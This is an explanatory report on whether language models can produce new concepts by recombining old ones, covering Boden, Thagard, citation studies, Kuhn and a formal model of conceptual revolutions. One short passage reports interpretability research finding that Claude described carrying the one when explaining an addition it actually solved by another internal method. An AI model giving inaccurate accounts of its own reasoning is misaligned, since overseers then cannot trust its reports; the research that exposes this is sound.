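# Can language models make conceptual breakthroughs by recombining existing concepts?

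## What counts as a new concept, and how a language model might produce one

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Such programs now do a good deal of research mathematics. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that people had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can also produce the kind of new concept that lets them ask new questions in their field. Scientists often describe new concepts as combinations of older ones, and language models are good at combining what they have read, so much of the disagreement is about whether combination is enough.

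The same article gives a simple example. A person who knows only the counting numbers can subtract two from three but has no answer for "two minus three". A calculator built on those numbers could not answer it either, however fast it was. Answering it requires the concept of a negative number, which mathematicians took a long time to accept. In the third century, the Greek mathematician Diophantus called an equation absurd because its solution was negative. At about the same time in China, Liu Hui set out rules for adding and subtracting negative numbers, using red counting rods for gains and black rods for losses. Some fourteen centuries later, Leibniz still thought negative numbers were invalid, though he calculated with them.

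### Concepts and recombination

Philosophers and psychologists usually treat concepts as the parts from which people build thoughts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, adds that a thinker can recombine these parts freely. On an influential view, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) ties concepts to categorising, inferring and learning. A working definition based on both sources is that a concept is a reusable idea that lets its holder classify things, draw inferences and ask questions. The concept of a negative number, for example, lets people classify debts and temperatures below zero together. It also lets a bookkeeper infer that cancelling a debt of three is worth as much as gaining three, and it raises new questions, such as what the product of two negative numbers is.

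A conceptual breakthrough is a new concept that other people reuse and that makes new questions or explanations possible. Recombination means making an idea by joining, transferring or blending existing ideas. Even a simple combination can have features that its parts lack. In Shea's example, people picture a dog or a cat for "pet" and a salmon or a trout for "fish", but for "pet fish" they picture something like a goldfish.

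Negative numbers are a recombination of existing concepts, at least in hindsight, because mathematicians can build them from counting numbers alone. They write each integer as a pair (a, b), read as "a minus b", and treat (a, b) and (c, d) as the same number whenever a + d = b + c. Two minus three, usually written −1, is then the pair (2, 3), which is the same number as (0, 1) because 2 + 1 = 3 + 0. Diophantus also had counting numbers and addition, but he did not develop the concept of negative numbers.

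In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) grants that every new definition is at some level built from primitives, the concepts a field takes as given. If every definition therefore counts as recombination, the answer to this report's question is yes, but uninformative. The real dispute is whether a process that joins known ideas would ever produce the right new one, and whether it would also identify that idea as the right one.

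### Solving a problem, finding a link, introducing a concept

People who discuss AI and discovery often fail to distinguish three achievements: solving a stated problem, finding a new link between known ideas, and introducing a concept that others reuse.

*The next Fourier transform* (Fanelli, 2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to distinguish solving a problem from changing the structure of a field. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and it remained open until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Earlier mathematicians, among them Gerhard Frey and Kenneth Ribet, had already connected Fermat's equation with elliptic curves and modular forms, two subjects that seem remote from it. Wiles completed a decisive part of that structure and introduced methods that apply beyond Fermat's equation, so the same work can both solve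 a problem and change the structure of a field.

Gangloff's example of a new link is 2021 work on knots by Davies and colleagues. They trained a model to relate two sets of quantities that describe a knot, one from algebra and one from geometry, and found a strong correlation. Mathematicians could already calculate both sets, but nobody had related them in this way. A human mathematician then had to construct the theorem that explained the correlation.

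Évariste Galois introduced the concept of a group to explain which equations can be solved using roots and ordinary arithmetic. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula of this kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but it remained unclear why some particular equations of that degree do have such solutions. Galois assigned each equation a group, the set of rearrangements of its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations among them. The structure of this group determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Mathematicians then began asking questions about groups that had nothing to do with finding formulas.

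A proof can be confirmed before anyone knows whether it contains a new concept, as happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced the proof in November 2026 with Claude, the company's language model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. At that time, the Hindustan Times reported, mathematicians still could not tell whether it contained any new concept. Mathematicians call the making of definitions and frameworks theory building. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes a test of AI systems on research mathematics, ranks finding the right definitions, frameworks and conjectures at least as high as proving theorems.

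### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of the debate uses terms from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and describes three ways it happens.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity searches what Boden calls a conceptual space, the set of ideas that people can state and judge under a field's current concepts and rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move startled expert players but broke no rule of the game. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, had to drop the rule that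 all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. That change opened up aromatic chemistry.

Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since any change of rule, however small, permits something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental, though later writers have tried to draw the line formally. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's scheme into three reasoning procedures for language models: borrowing structure from another source, varying a candidate solution under fixed rules, and changing the assumptions that determine which solutions are allowed.

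In 2009 Boden thought that combinational creativity, the easiest kind for people, was the hardest for computers. A program could combine stored ideas endlessly, but it lacked the rich knowledge of the world that people use to recognize the few combinations worth keeping. Language models have since absorbed much of that knowledge from text. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for generating research ideas with these models and places most of them at the combinational or exploratory level. It classifies the methods largely by how they work, so the labels indicate what to expect from a method more than what it has achieved.

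Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls P-creative (P for psychological), from ideas that nobody has had before, which she calls H-creative (H for historical). Children have P-creative ideas all the time that have been in the textbooks for years, as she observes in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), a general-audience essay for the National Humanities Center. A claim of a breakthrough requires H-creativity. Fanelli's finer scale for AI systems distinguishes ideas that are new to the prompt, to the exchange with the system, to the problem's field, or to mathematics. Only the last supports an outright claim of invention, though bringing a known idea into a field that has never used it can still reorganise that field.

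### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. To prepare for training, software splits text into pieces, each a word or part of a word. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training program then checks which piece actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to give that piece a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of pieces.

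No programmer tells the network what to look for in the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each layer turns its input into a more abstract form, and that the features at every layer emerge from training. An internal representation is a pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for something, whether or not a word exists for it. For example, in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness active each time. The model then put the result into the language of the question.

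Developers then train the model further, using people's ratings to favour the kind of answers they prefer. More recently, developers have also given it problems with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that succeed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits this second method with the reasoning models that have appeared since 2024, which learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack from a bad start and check their own work. Each piece of text the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a long calculation can build on results it has already written down. Some of the work is done internally, and in July 2026 Anthropic described internal patterns that let Claude handle a concept without writing it down.

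A language-model agent is a model that pursues a task by working in a loop with tools, notes and memory. The model writes a request, such as to search for papers, run a program or check a proof in Lean. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. Notes saved in files let the agent keep working on a task that involves more text than the model can take in at once. An agent can therefore test a definition, find that it fails on an example, and revise it, which a model that answers in one go cannot do.

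Simple counting suggests that a program trained to predict the next word can do more than repeat sentences from its training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty pieces, and a training text of ten trillion pieces contains at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the other strings are nonsense, but the model has to give a probability to any of them that comes up, and it cannot do so by looking them up. It has to use regularities that carry over to new text.

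Experiments inside models support this on a small scale. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they saw it activate a representation of Texas and then reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was combining two facts rather than repeating a memorised answer. For 36 + 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that calculated its last digit. Claude had developed this method itself during training, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

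Gangloff is more skeptical of such evidence, citing a study by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb and no general procedure. Both findings are compatible with a model that writes new sentences, but neither shows that it can write one containing a new concept.

### Four criteria for a breakthrough

A candidate breakthrough by a language model should meet four conditions: the concept was absent from the training data, it is correct or useful, other people reuse it, and the person who wrote the prompt did not supply it.

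Absence from the training data is the hardest criterion to establish, because developers train models on more text than anyone can read and often keep its contents private. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says it is difficult to tell whether a model's "novel" concept is original or a clever recombination of what the model has read. *First Proof Second Batch* avoids this difficulty for proofs by using problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. It offers no concrete proposal for a similar test of definitions and frameworks.

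Correctness is easy to test for a theorem, since Lean can check its proof. A definition can be consistent and still be of no interest, so it has to be judged mostly by its usefulness, which people can be slow to see. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

Reuse is the best way to tell a new concept from something merely new. Gangloff suggests a rule of thumb that a new counterexample tends to be long and specific to its problem, whereas a new concept tends to be short and opens up results that nobody could prove before. Fanelli describes reuse in terms of c(P → Q), the difficulty of carrying a way of thinking from problem P to problem Q. A conceptual revolution changes this difficulty substantially across a broad family of problems, and the change lasts after the field has absorbed the idea.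 Fanelli wants the family chosen independently of the idea under test, because an enthusiast could otherwise list only the problems that it had helped. The drawback is that reuse takes time, so a concept that appeared in the autumn of 2026 can show only early signs of it by December.

The last condition, from Fanelli, is that a system reach a new way of representing a problem without anyone telling it to use that representation. A problem statement can also help in less obvious ways. Gangloff notes that AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, two systems that propose mathematical objects and score them automatically, start from a statement that already fixes what kind of object to look for, such as a set or a sequence. Alan Turing had no such statement in 1936. He had to see that the work of a human clerk following a rulebook could be formalised at all before he could define a computing machine. Anyone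 judging a machine's concept should therefore ask who chose the kind of object, as well as who found the example.

### The main positions

One camp holds that new concepts are recombinations of old ones, and that a model with enough search and good enough judgement will reach them. Gangloff disagrees, arguing that recombination searches among existing kinds of object and cannot supply a new kind. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly finds that current systems are strong at solving problems within a given space but limited at recognizing that the space needs a new primitive. According to *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (2026), new primitives in mathematics have historically come from nature, and reasoning alone cannot replace that source. Zahavy, in a 2026 paper that Gangloff answers, traces Einstein's theory of gravity to imagined physical sensation and doubts that a language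 model has any equivalent. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, set aside the discoverer's mental capacities and argue that an AI system makes a discovery when it reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge.

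## The view that new scientific concepts are recombinations of older ones

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the writer Arthur Koestler argued that discoveries, jokes and works of art all come about through what he called bisociation. Routine thinking stays within one frame of reference, such as the rules of chess, while bisociation means seeing one thing in two frames that usually have nothing to do with each other. One of his examples is the story of Archimedes, who had to find the volume of an ornate crown without melting it down. Archimedes already knew that the water rises when someone gets into a bath. According to the story, he realized in the bath that the rise measures the volume of whatever is in the water, so he could measure the crown the same way. His discovery combined what he already knew about baths and about volumes.

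Some scientists have described their own thinking as combining ideas. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites Albert Einstein, who thought "combinatorial play" essential to productive thought, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who remembered feeling ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, held that artistic genius is innate, unteachable, and a mystery even to those who have it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If creativity is combination, psychologists can study how it works and programmers can try to reproduce it.

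### Thagard's theory

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard has worked out the view in most detail. In his 1984 paper *Conceptual Combination and Scientific Discovery*, he proposed that scientists form new concepts by combining ones they already have. Earlier philosophers of science, such as Carl Hempel, had tried to base scientific concepts directly on experience.

Most combinations are mundane, like "blue car". Thagard (1997), in *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations*, suggests that people interpret them by looking for the reading that fits together best. For example, a "court philosopher" is a philosopher who serves a royal court, and the possible inferences include "is a person", "serves a court" and "is a court". Some pairs of inferences support each other and others conflict. Thagard's model satisfies a supporting link by accepting or rejecting both inferences,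 and a conflicting link by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the best reading satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

Suppose, using made-up weights, that "is a person" supports "serves a court" (weight 2), and that "is a court" conflicts with both "is a person" (weight 3) and "serves a court" (weight 1). Accepting all three inferences satisfies only the supporting link, for a total of 2. Rejecting "is a court" and accepting the other two satisfies all three links, for a total of 6.

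Sometimes matching the associations of two words produces no reading that makes much sense, and people draw an analogy instead. Thagard once saw the phrase "web potato" on a magazine cover and could not interpret it until he remembered "couch potato", slang for someone who watches too much television. He then understood that a web potato was someone who spends too much time on the web. In other cases people form a hypothesis to explain the combination, which philosophers call abduction, as when they work out how a blind person might have become a lawyer. Thagard conjectures that the most creative combinations come from analogy and abduction, so his theory involves much more than placing two words side by side.

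Thagard later extended the theory to nerve cells. *From Something Old to Something New* (Sanches de Oliveira, 2022) describes his "combinatorial conjecture" that all creativity results from combining mental representations by an operation called convolution. The representations can be images, sounds or movements as well as words. Thagard treats each one as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons, which can be written as a list of numbers. In the usual form of convolution, each entry of the new list is a sum of products, cₖ = Σⱼ aⱼbₖ₋ⱼ, with positions wrapping around at the ends of the list. Convolving (1, 2, 0) with (0, 1, 3) gives (6, 1, 5), whereas adding them gives (1, 3, 3). The new pattern can therefore have properties that neither of the old ones had. Thagard compares the process to braiding hair, because the separate strands can still be recovered.

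Thagard also argues that emotion, in the form of the "Aha!" feeling, helps thinkers identify which combinations are worth pursuing. The reviewers of his 2012 book *The Cognitive Science of Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews were not sure that emotion helps much with this. They also thought his computer models were underspecified, and they found almost no systematic evidence in the book about how scientists think, apart from one brief historical chapter.

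### How Darwin formed the concept of natural selection

Natural selection is one of Thagard's main examples. Breeders had long known that young animals differ slightly from one another and tend to resemble their parents, so they could change a stock over several generations by choosing which animals bred. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human populations tend to grow faster than their food supply, and that hunger, disease and other checks hold them back. Charles Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and applied the argument to all animals and plants, with the resulting struggle for existence taking the place of the breeder. Individuals with features that help them survive leave more young, so those features spread without anyone choosing them.

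In Thagard's terms, natural selection was an analogy, because it carried over the pattern of breeding. It was also an abduction, because Darwin proposed the struggle for existence as a hypothesis about how selection could happen in nature. He had to alter both older ideas to make them fit. He removed the breeder's purpose from selection, and he used population pressure to explain why species change, whereas Malthus had used it to explain why human misery persists.

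The combined concept did things that neither of its sources could do. It let biologists treat a woodpecker's beak, a moth's camouflage and, much later, bacteria's resistance to antibiotics as results of one process. It explained why living things seem designed for their surroundings without assuming a designer. It also raised new questions that worried Darwin, such as how sterile worker ants could have evolved and why peacocks have such cumbersome tails.

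Later biologists used the concept of natural selection to calculate how fast a trait could spread. Suppose that 1% of a population has a helpful trait, that each offspring inherits from a single parent, and that individuals with the trait leave 10% more offspring than the others. The ratio of those with the trait to those without starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. It reaches 99 to 1 after about 96 generations, because 1.1⁹⁶ is roughly 99 × 99. A small advantage can thus transform a population within a hundred generations, which is a short time for many species. No one would have expected this in the wild from breeders' knowledge alone.

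Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, and he too credited Malthus. The same book helped both men reach the same concept, which is good evidence that the older ideas mattered. But knowing those ideas was clearly not sufficient, since many educated people in Britain had read Malthus and knew something about breeding, and almost none of them thought of natural selection.

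### Thagard's test on 200 cases

According to Simonton, Thagard also analysed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, and could break down every one into a combination. Simonton adds that this holds even for discoveries that Boden would call exploratory or transformational, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity.

The score of 200 out of 200 is weaker evidence than it appears. The lists contain only successes, so they cannot show how often combining ideas fails. The analysis also started from finished discoveries, and an analyst who already knows the discovery can choose component concepts that fit it. The evidence would be stronger if Thagard had applied the same coding to cases that a rival theory regards as exceptions, and if the coders had not known which theory was being tested.

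Simonton accepts the combinatorial view but points out that most combinations are not creative. He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The number p is the probability that the scientist thinks of it at the start, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the scientist knows about its usefulness beforehand. The idea's creativity for that person is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

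An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A standard method for a standard problem scores almost zero, because the scientist thinks of it immediately and knows it will work. A perpetual motion machine scores zero, however ingenious, because it cannot work. The formula multiplies the three factors, so a single low one makes the score low, and Simonton expects most combinations to score near zero. Scientists cannot know in advance which ideas will be useful, so they have to test each promising one in the laboratory or in a thought experiment.

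Simonton calls this kind of search blind, meaning that an idea's chance of success does not affect how likely a scientist is to think of it. Thagard objects that discovery is never wholly blind. For example, once Galileo had pointed his telescope in the right direction, his interests and background knowledge made him far more likely to think "Jupiter has moons" than "Rome has toes". Sanches de Oliveira considers this objection unfair, because Simonton says that blind variation is seldom random and that a second stage selects the useful results. Simonton and Thagard both think that discovery is combination, but they disagree about how much knowledge affects which combinations scientists form before testing begins.

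### Evidence from papers and patents

Researchers have also looked for combinations in publication records, which cover ordinary work as well as famous discoveries. In the best-known study, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. They used each paper's reference list as a sign of the knowledge it draws on. A paper that cites articles in journals A and B counts as pairing the two journals.

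Some pairs are common simply because everyone cites the journals involved. To allow for this, Uzzi and colleagues had a computer swap citations at random between papers. The swapping preserved how many citations each paper made and received, and how these were spread over time. They then gave each pair of journals a z score:

z = (actual number of pairings − average number in the shuffled networks) ÷ standard deviation in the shuffled networks.

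Suppose the shuffled networks pair two journals 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the real papers pair them 250 times, z is 20 and the pair is conventional. At 20 times, z is −3 and the pair is atypical. In the actual 1980 data, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper that cites five different journals has ten such pairs, and a typical paper has many more. Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper by the median and 10th percentile of its pairs' z scores. The median shows how conventional the paper is in general. The 10th percentile, the score that only a tenth of its pairs fall below, shows whether it also contains some unusual pairs.

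Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had one below zero. Even the 10th-percentile z score was below zero in only about 41% of papers. Pairing journals from different disciplines did not guarantee novelty either, since only 40.1% of such pairs were atypical.

Uzzi and colleagues then looked at "hits", which they defined as papers in the top 5% by citations over the eight years after publication.

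| General conventionality | Unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 9.11 |
| High | No | 5.82 |
| Low | Yes | 5.33 |
| Low | No | 2.05 |

Papers did best when they added a few unusual pairs to a very familiar base. Impact peaked among papers more conventional than 85 to 95% of the rest, and the general pattern held across 243 fields. Teams of three or more were 37.7% more likely than single authors to include unusual pairs, without becoming less conventional overall. This supports a modest version of the recombination view, in which a new link is most useful to people who already know a subject well. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because one paper in twenty counts as a hit by this definition and very few of those introduce a concept that changes a field.

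Two other large studies point in a similar direction. Youn and colleagues (2015) used the patent office's technology codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010. New codes came to appear much more slowly, but inventors kept combining existing codes in new ways at a steady rate. Shi and Evans (2023) built a model that predicts which combinations of keywords and cited journals will appear in papers and patents. Work whose combinations the model rated improbable was more likely to be among the most cited. Such work came most often from researchers who took methods from their own field to an audience in a distant one.

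### Do breakthroughs combine ideas or replace them?

Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, think that this research has misled people about AI. They are responding to Martin Weitzman's theory of economic growth, in which new ideas come from pairing old ones, and to the hope that AI will speed up discovery by searching through the pairs. They think breakthroughs happen when a new idea competes with an old one and replaces it. Nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb, because a light bulb is a better source of light. A microwave oven with a built-in television is a new combination and perhaps a useful one, but it will not replace either microwaves or televisions. They expect combinations of distant ideas generally to fail to replace their sources, because such a combination would have to do what each source does, and do it better.

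To measure replacement, Li and colleagues use the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R).

If 60 later papers cite only the paper itself, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A high score suggests that researchers have stopped going back to the older work.

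Li and colleagues asked twenty scientists from nine disciplines to each name three to ten papers that had disrupted their field. These papers had an average disruption index (D) of 0.21, which put them in the top 2%, so the index agrees reasonably well with expert opinion. The team then selected the articles with a positive D from 34.8 million published between 1900 and 2010, and paired each with its most influential reference. In 48% of the pairs, both papers were in the same research field, 24 times the share expected from random pairing. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a disruptive paper usually competes with an older one on the same topic.

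They also measured how widely each paper drew on other fields. They used a language model to turn the name of each field into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related fields, and took the greatest distance between any two fields among a paper's references. Papers that drew on more distant fields tended to be less disruptive, in every discipline, period and team size they examined. They also followed 3,382 papers from an early version to a later one, on average 1.84 years apart, and found that when authors broadened the range of fields, the later version tended to be less disruptive.

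The evidence for competition is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Most papers of any kind build on work in their own field, so random pairing is an easy standard to beat. A comparison with undisruptive papers would be a better way to learn what makes a breakthrough different. The scientists in the survey were also asked for work that had disrupted their fields, which encouraged them to name replacements for earlier work. The way the index is calculated may explain part of its link with distance. When authors add references from another field, later papers have more chances to cite one of them, which increases B or R and lowers a positive D even if the central idea is the same.

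A concept can combine older ideas from several places and still replace the previous answer to a single question. Natural selection competed with the belief that God had created each species separately, and Darwin built it from ideas about breeding and population. Li and colleagues mention that Einstein's curved space and time replaced Newton's flat version, but Einstein described the curvature with a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the previous century. However, Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the cruder strategy of joining ideas because they are far apart and hoping that something important comes out. Uzzi and colleagues' results are too, since the most successful papers they studied were conventional in most respects.

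### What publication records miss

All of these studies use references or codes as stand-ins for concepts, but these don't always match the concepts a work combines. Authors choose references partly to make new work look familiar. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had used his new calculus to develop them. Someone studying the citations in the *Principia* would find the geometry but miss the calculus. Authors also add references out of politeness or because a reviewer asked for them. Journal pairs are also an imprecise measure, because two articles from one pair of journals may have nothing in common with another two from the same pair.

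Patent codes have a different weakness because they record how officials came to sort inventions, which may differ from how the inventors thought of them. A patent office has no code for a new kind of device until officials recognise it as a kind, and they may then reclassify older patents. A study based on codes can show that inventors keep combining known technologies, but not where those technologies came from.

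Chan and Schunn (2015) followed ideas more directly by tracing the ancestry of many hundreds of concepts that people had proposed for a dozen problems on a website for collaborative innovation. Combining distant ideas made no difference to a concept's success on average, but concepts that built on earlier distant combinations did better more consistently. This fits the history of natural selection, which Darwin worked on for about twenty years before he published it. It also suggests why studies of single papers find mixed results, since an unusual combination may need several rounds of revision before it is any good. But these concepts were proposals for practical problems, and a theory in physics or biology may develop differently.

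### Whether the claim is too easy to satisfy

The combinatorial view is uninformative if every idea counts as a combination once someone has analysed it. Sanches de Oliveira illustrates this with an example from the psychologist William James. An experienced drinker of lemonade can pick out its sourness, sweetness and cold, but a child trying it for the first time tastes a single flavour and learns to distinguish these qualities later. It would be a mistake to conclude that the child's experience was built from separate experiences of sour, sweet and cold. Similarly, the parts an analyst finds in a scientific idea may be products of the analysis that the scientist never combined.

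Negative numbers, for example, can be defined using pairs of counting numbers, but people were calculating with negative numbers long before that definition existed. The definition therefore shows that the concept can be built from counting numbers, but not how anyone came to think of it.

The claim that a new concept recombines older ones is more informative when the older concepts can be identified independently of the new one. Natural selection is an example. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin began with the breeding of domestic animals and plants and described the struggle for existence as Malthus's doctrine applied to all living things. His notebooks record that he was reading Malthus while developing the theory. These documents could have contradicted the claim that Darwin combined the two ideas.

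Some general versions of the theory can also be tested. Thagard denies that a new concept can arise from blind changes to a single older one, as a mutation changes a gene, so a clear case of that kind would count against him. Convolution is a hypothesis about neurons, and experiments on the brain might refute it. Simonton predicts that scientists who produce more ideas will also produce more good ones, because they cannot tell beforehand which ideas will be good. These claims are more informative than the claim that every discovery has parts. They also show the main thing the theory has yet to explain, which is how a thinker finds the right combination and recognises it.

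### From people to language models

Researchers who saw creativity as an ordinary mental process hoped early on to reproduce it in machines. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said they would have a satisfactory theory of creative thought if they could build a mechanism that thinks creatively and state the principles on which it works.

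In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke responds to the common objection that language models can at best reshuffle ideas people have already had, because they estimate the next piece of text from their training data. He argues that people also form new ideas by recombining what they have read or experienced, mostly unconsciously, and that nobody can have an idea wholly separate from that material. On his view, if reshuffling prevented models from having new ideas, it would prevent people from having them too.

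This is a good answer to the objection as stated. Anyone who thinks that recombination disqualifies a model has to explain what Darwin did besides recombine concepts, or how a model's way of recombining differs from his. But the argument only removes a reason for thinking that models cannot make conceptual breakthroughs. It doesn't show that they can, just as knowing Shakespeare's vocabulary doesn't show that a person could write *Hamlet*.

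Goedecke acknowledged that, when he wrote, he could find no notable new idea from a language model, which surprised him because models have read so much more than any person. He wondered whether they needed to do physical experiments, but mathematics seemed to count against that explanation, since it requires no laboratory and models had produced no interesting results there either. He also suggested that nobody had yet built good enough software for drawing ideas out of them. His description of mathematics was out of date by 2026, at least for solving problems.

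He also raises a problem about credit that later results have not solved. Suppose someone connects a random number generator to a program that checks whether a number is prime. The pair will find primes that nobody has written down before, but it would be odd to call the generator clever enough to invent them. A model deserves credit for a combination only if its suggestions are much better than random ones. Thagard applies the same standard to a human discoverer in his reply to Simonton about Galileo.

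The writer Andy Masley (2025) distinguishes new knowledge from new concepts in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*. He asked Claude how many servings of avocado toast would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, and it estimated roughly half a billion. Masley counts this as new knowledge because probably nobody had known it before and the model gave sources for its estimate. But he finds it hard to imagine a present-day model inventing negative numbers if its training data had contained no hint of them, because training rewards a model for staying within the concepts people already use. In his view, models can combine very different kinds of information and still be unable to form a radically new concept.

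Masley's argument applies best to the first stage of training, on human text. Later training on problems with checkable answers rewards a correct result even if no person would have reached it the same way. But it rewards a useful definition only if the definition helps solve one of those problems, so his doubt still partly applies.

In 2021, Thagard gave the leading AI systems low ratings for their use of concepts and analogies, among other abilities, and thought that closing the gaps would probably take centuries. In *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), he writes that he has never been so wrong so fast. He still holds that the new models use different kinds of representations and processes than human minds do. If he is right, people and models may both work by recombining concepts but be good at finding quite different combinations.

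## The view that breakthroughs need more than recombination

Most critics of the recombination view accept that scientists build on older ideas, but doubt that joining those ideas is enough to produce a concept that changes a field. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, reached this view by studying how people acquire new concepts. The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the AI researcher Tom Zahavy base their arguments on how language models learn, and both use Einstein's relativity as their main example.

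### Kuhn on changes of meaning

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn divided the history of a science into long periods of "normal science" and occasional revolutions. During normal science, researchers solve puzzles using a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions, methods and model solutions. Results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate until some researchers lose confidence in it and look for another.

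Kuhn thought that a revolution also changes what a field's words mean. Before Copernicus, astronomers called a body a planet if it wandered across the background of fixed stars. They counted seven, including the Sun and the Moon. The Earth could not be one, because people watched the planets wander from it. Copernicus counted six, including the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. Combining the old meanings into "the Earth is a planet" would have produced nonsense, because the sentence made sense only once "planet" meant a body that circles the Sun.

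Kuhn argued that "mass" changed its meaning between Newton's physics, where mass is conserved, and Einstein's, where it can be converted into energy. He later added that students must learn "force" and "mass" together, since each word gets part of its meaning from the law that connects them. If Kuhn is right, a thinker who only combines the old concepts will stay inside the old framework.

A recombination theorist can reply that the phrase "a body that circles the Sun" uses only words that earlier astronomers understood. Thagard made this reply in his 1992 book *Conceptual Revolutions*, where he described Copernicus as moving the Earth from one branch of a classification to another. Kuhn's argument shows that nobody could get the new idea by joining the old concept of a planet to the old concept of the Earth, but it leaves open whether combining other concepts from the same period would have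 been enough.

A language model can handle a change of meaning without much difficulty. It works out the sense of a word from context, and if someone defines a word in a new way, it will use that sense for the rest of the conversation. A breakthrough like Copernicus's also requires finding which word to redefine, without being told.

### A formal model of changing the rules

Schapiro, Black and Varshney, in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, combined Kuhn's account of revolutions with Boden's transformational creativity in a mathematical model. They start with the set of all statements that someone could write in a field's language. A constraint is a subset of these, namely the statements that it allows. A conceptual space is a finite network of constraints joined by arrows, where an arrow from u to v means that u presupposes v. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting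 point. Constraints with no outgoing arrows are axioms, and the rest are rules. The transformative potential of a constraint v is

T(v) = the number of constraints from which a path of arrows leads to v.

Their model of Earth-centred astronomy has four constraints. The predicted positions of the planets depend on a system of circles, in which each planet moves around a small circle whose centre moves around a larger one. This system depends on two axioms: the Earth is stationary at the centre, and heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. Nothing depends on the predictions, so their T is 0. The system of circles has a T of 1 because the predictions depend on it. Each axiom has a T of 2.

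Schapiro and colleagues prove that the constraint with the highest T is always an axiom, as long as the network contains at least one rule. Any rule R depends on some other constraint u. Everything that depends on R therefore also depends on u. Counting R itself, T(u) is at least T(R) + 1, so R cannot have the highest score.

The theorem explains why replacing "the Earth is at the centre" disturbed so much of astronomy. But T measures only how much would have to change. Replacing that axiom with "the Moon is at the centre" would also have scored 2. The scores also depend on how the network is drawn, since listing a separate prediction for each planet would raise T for both axioms.

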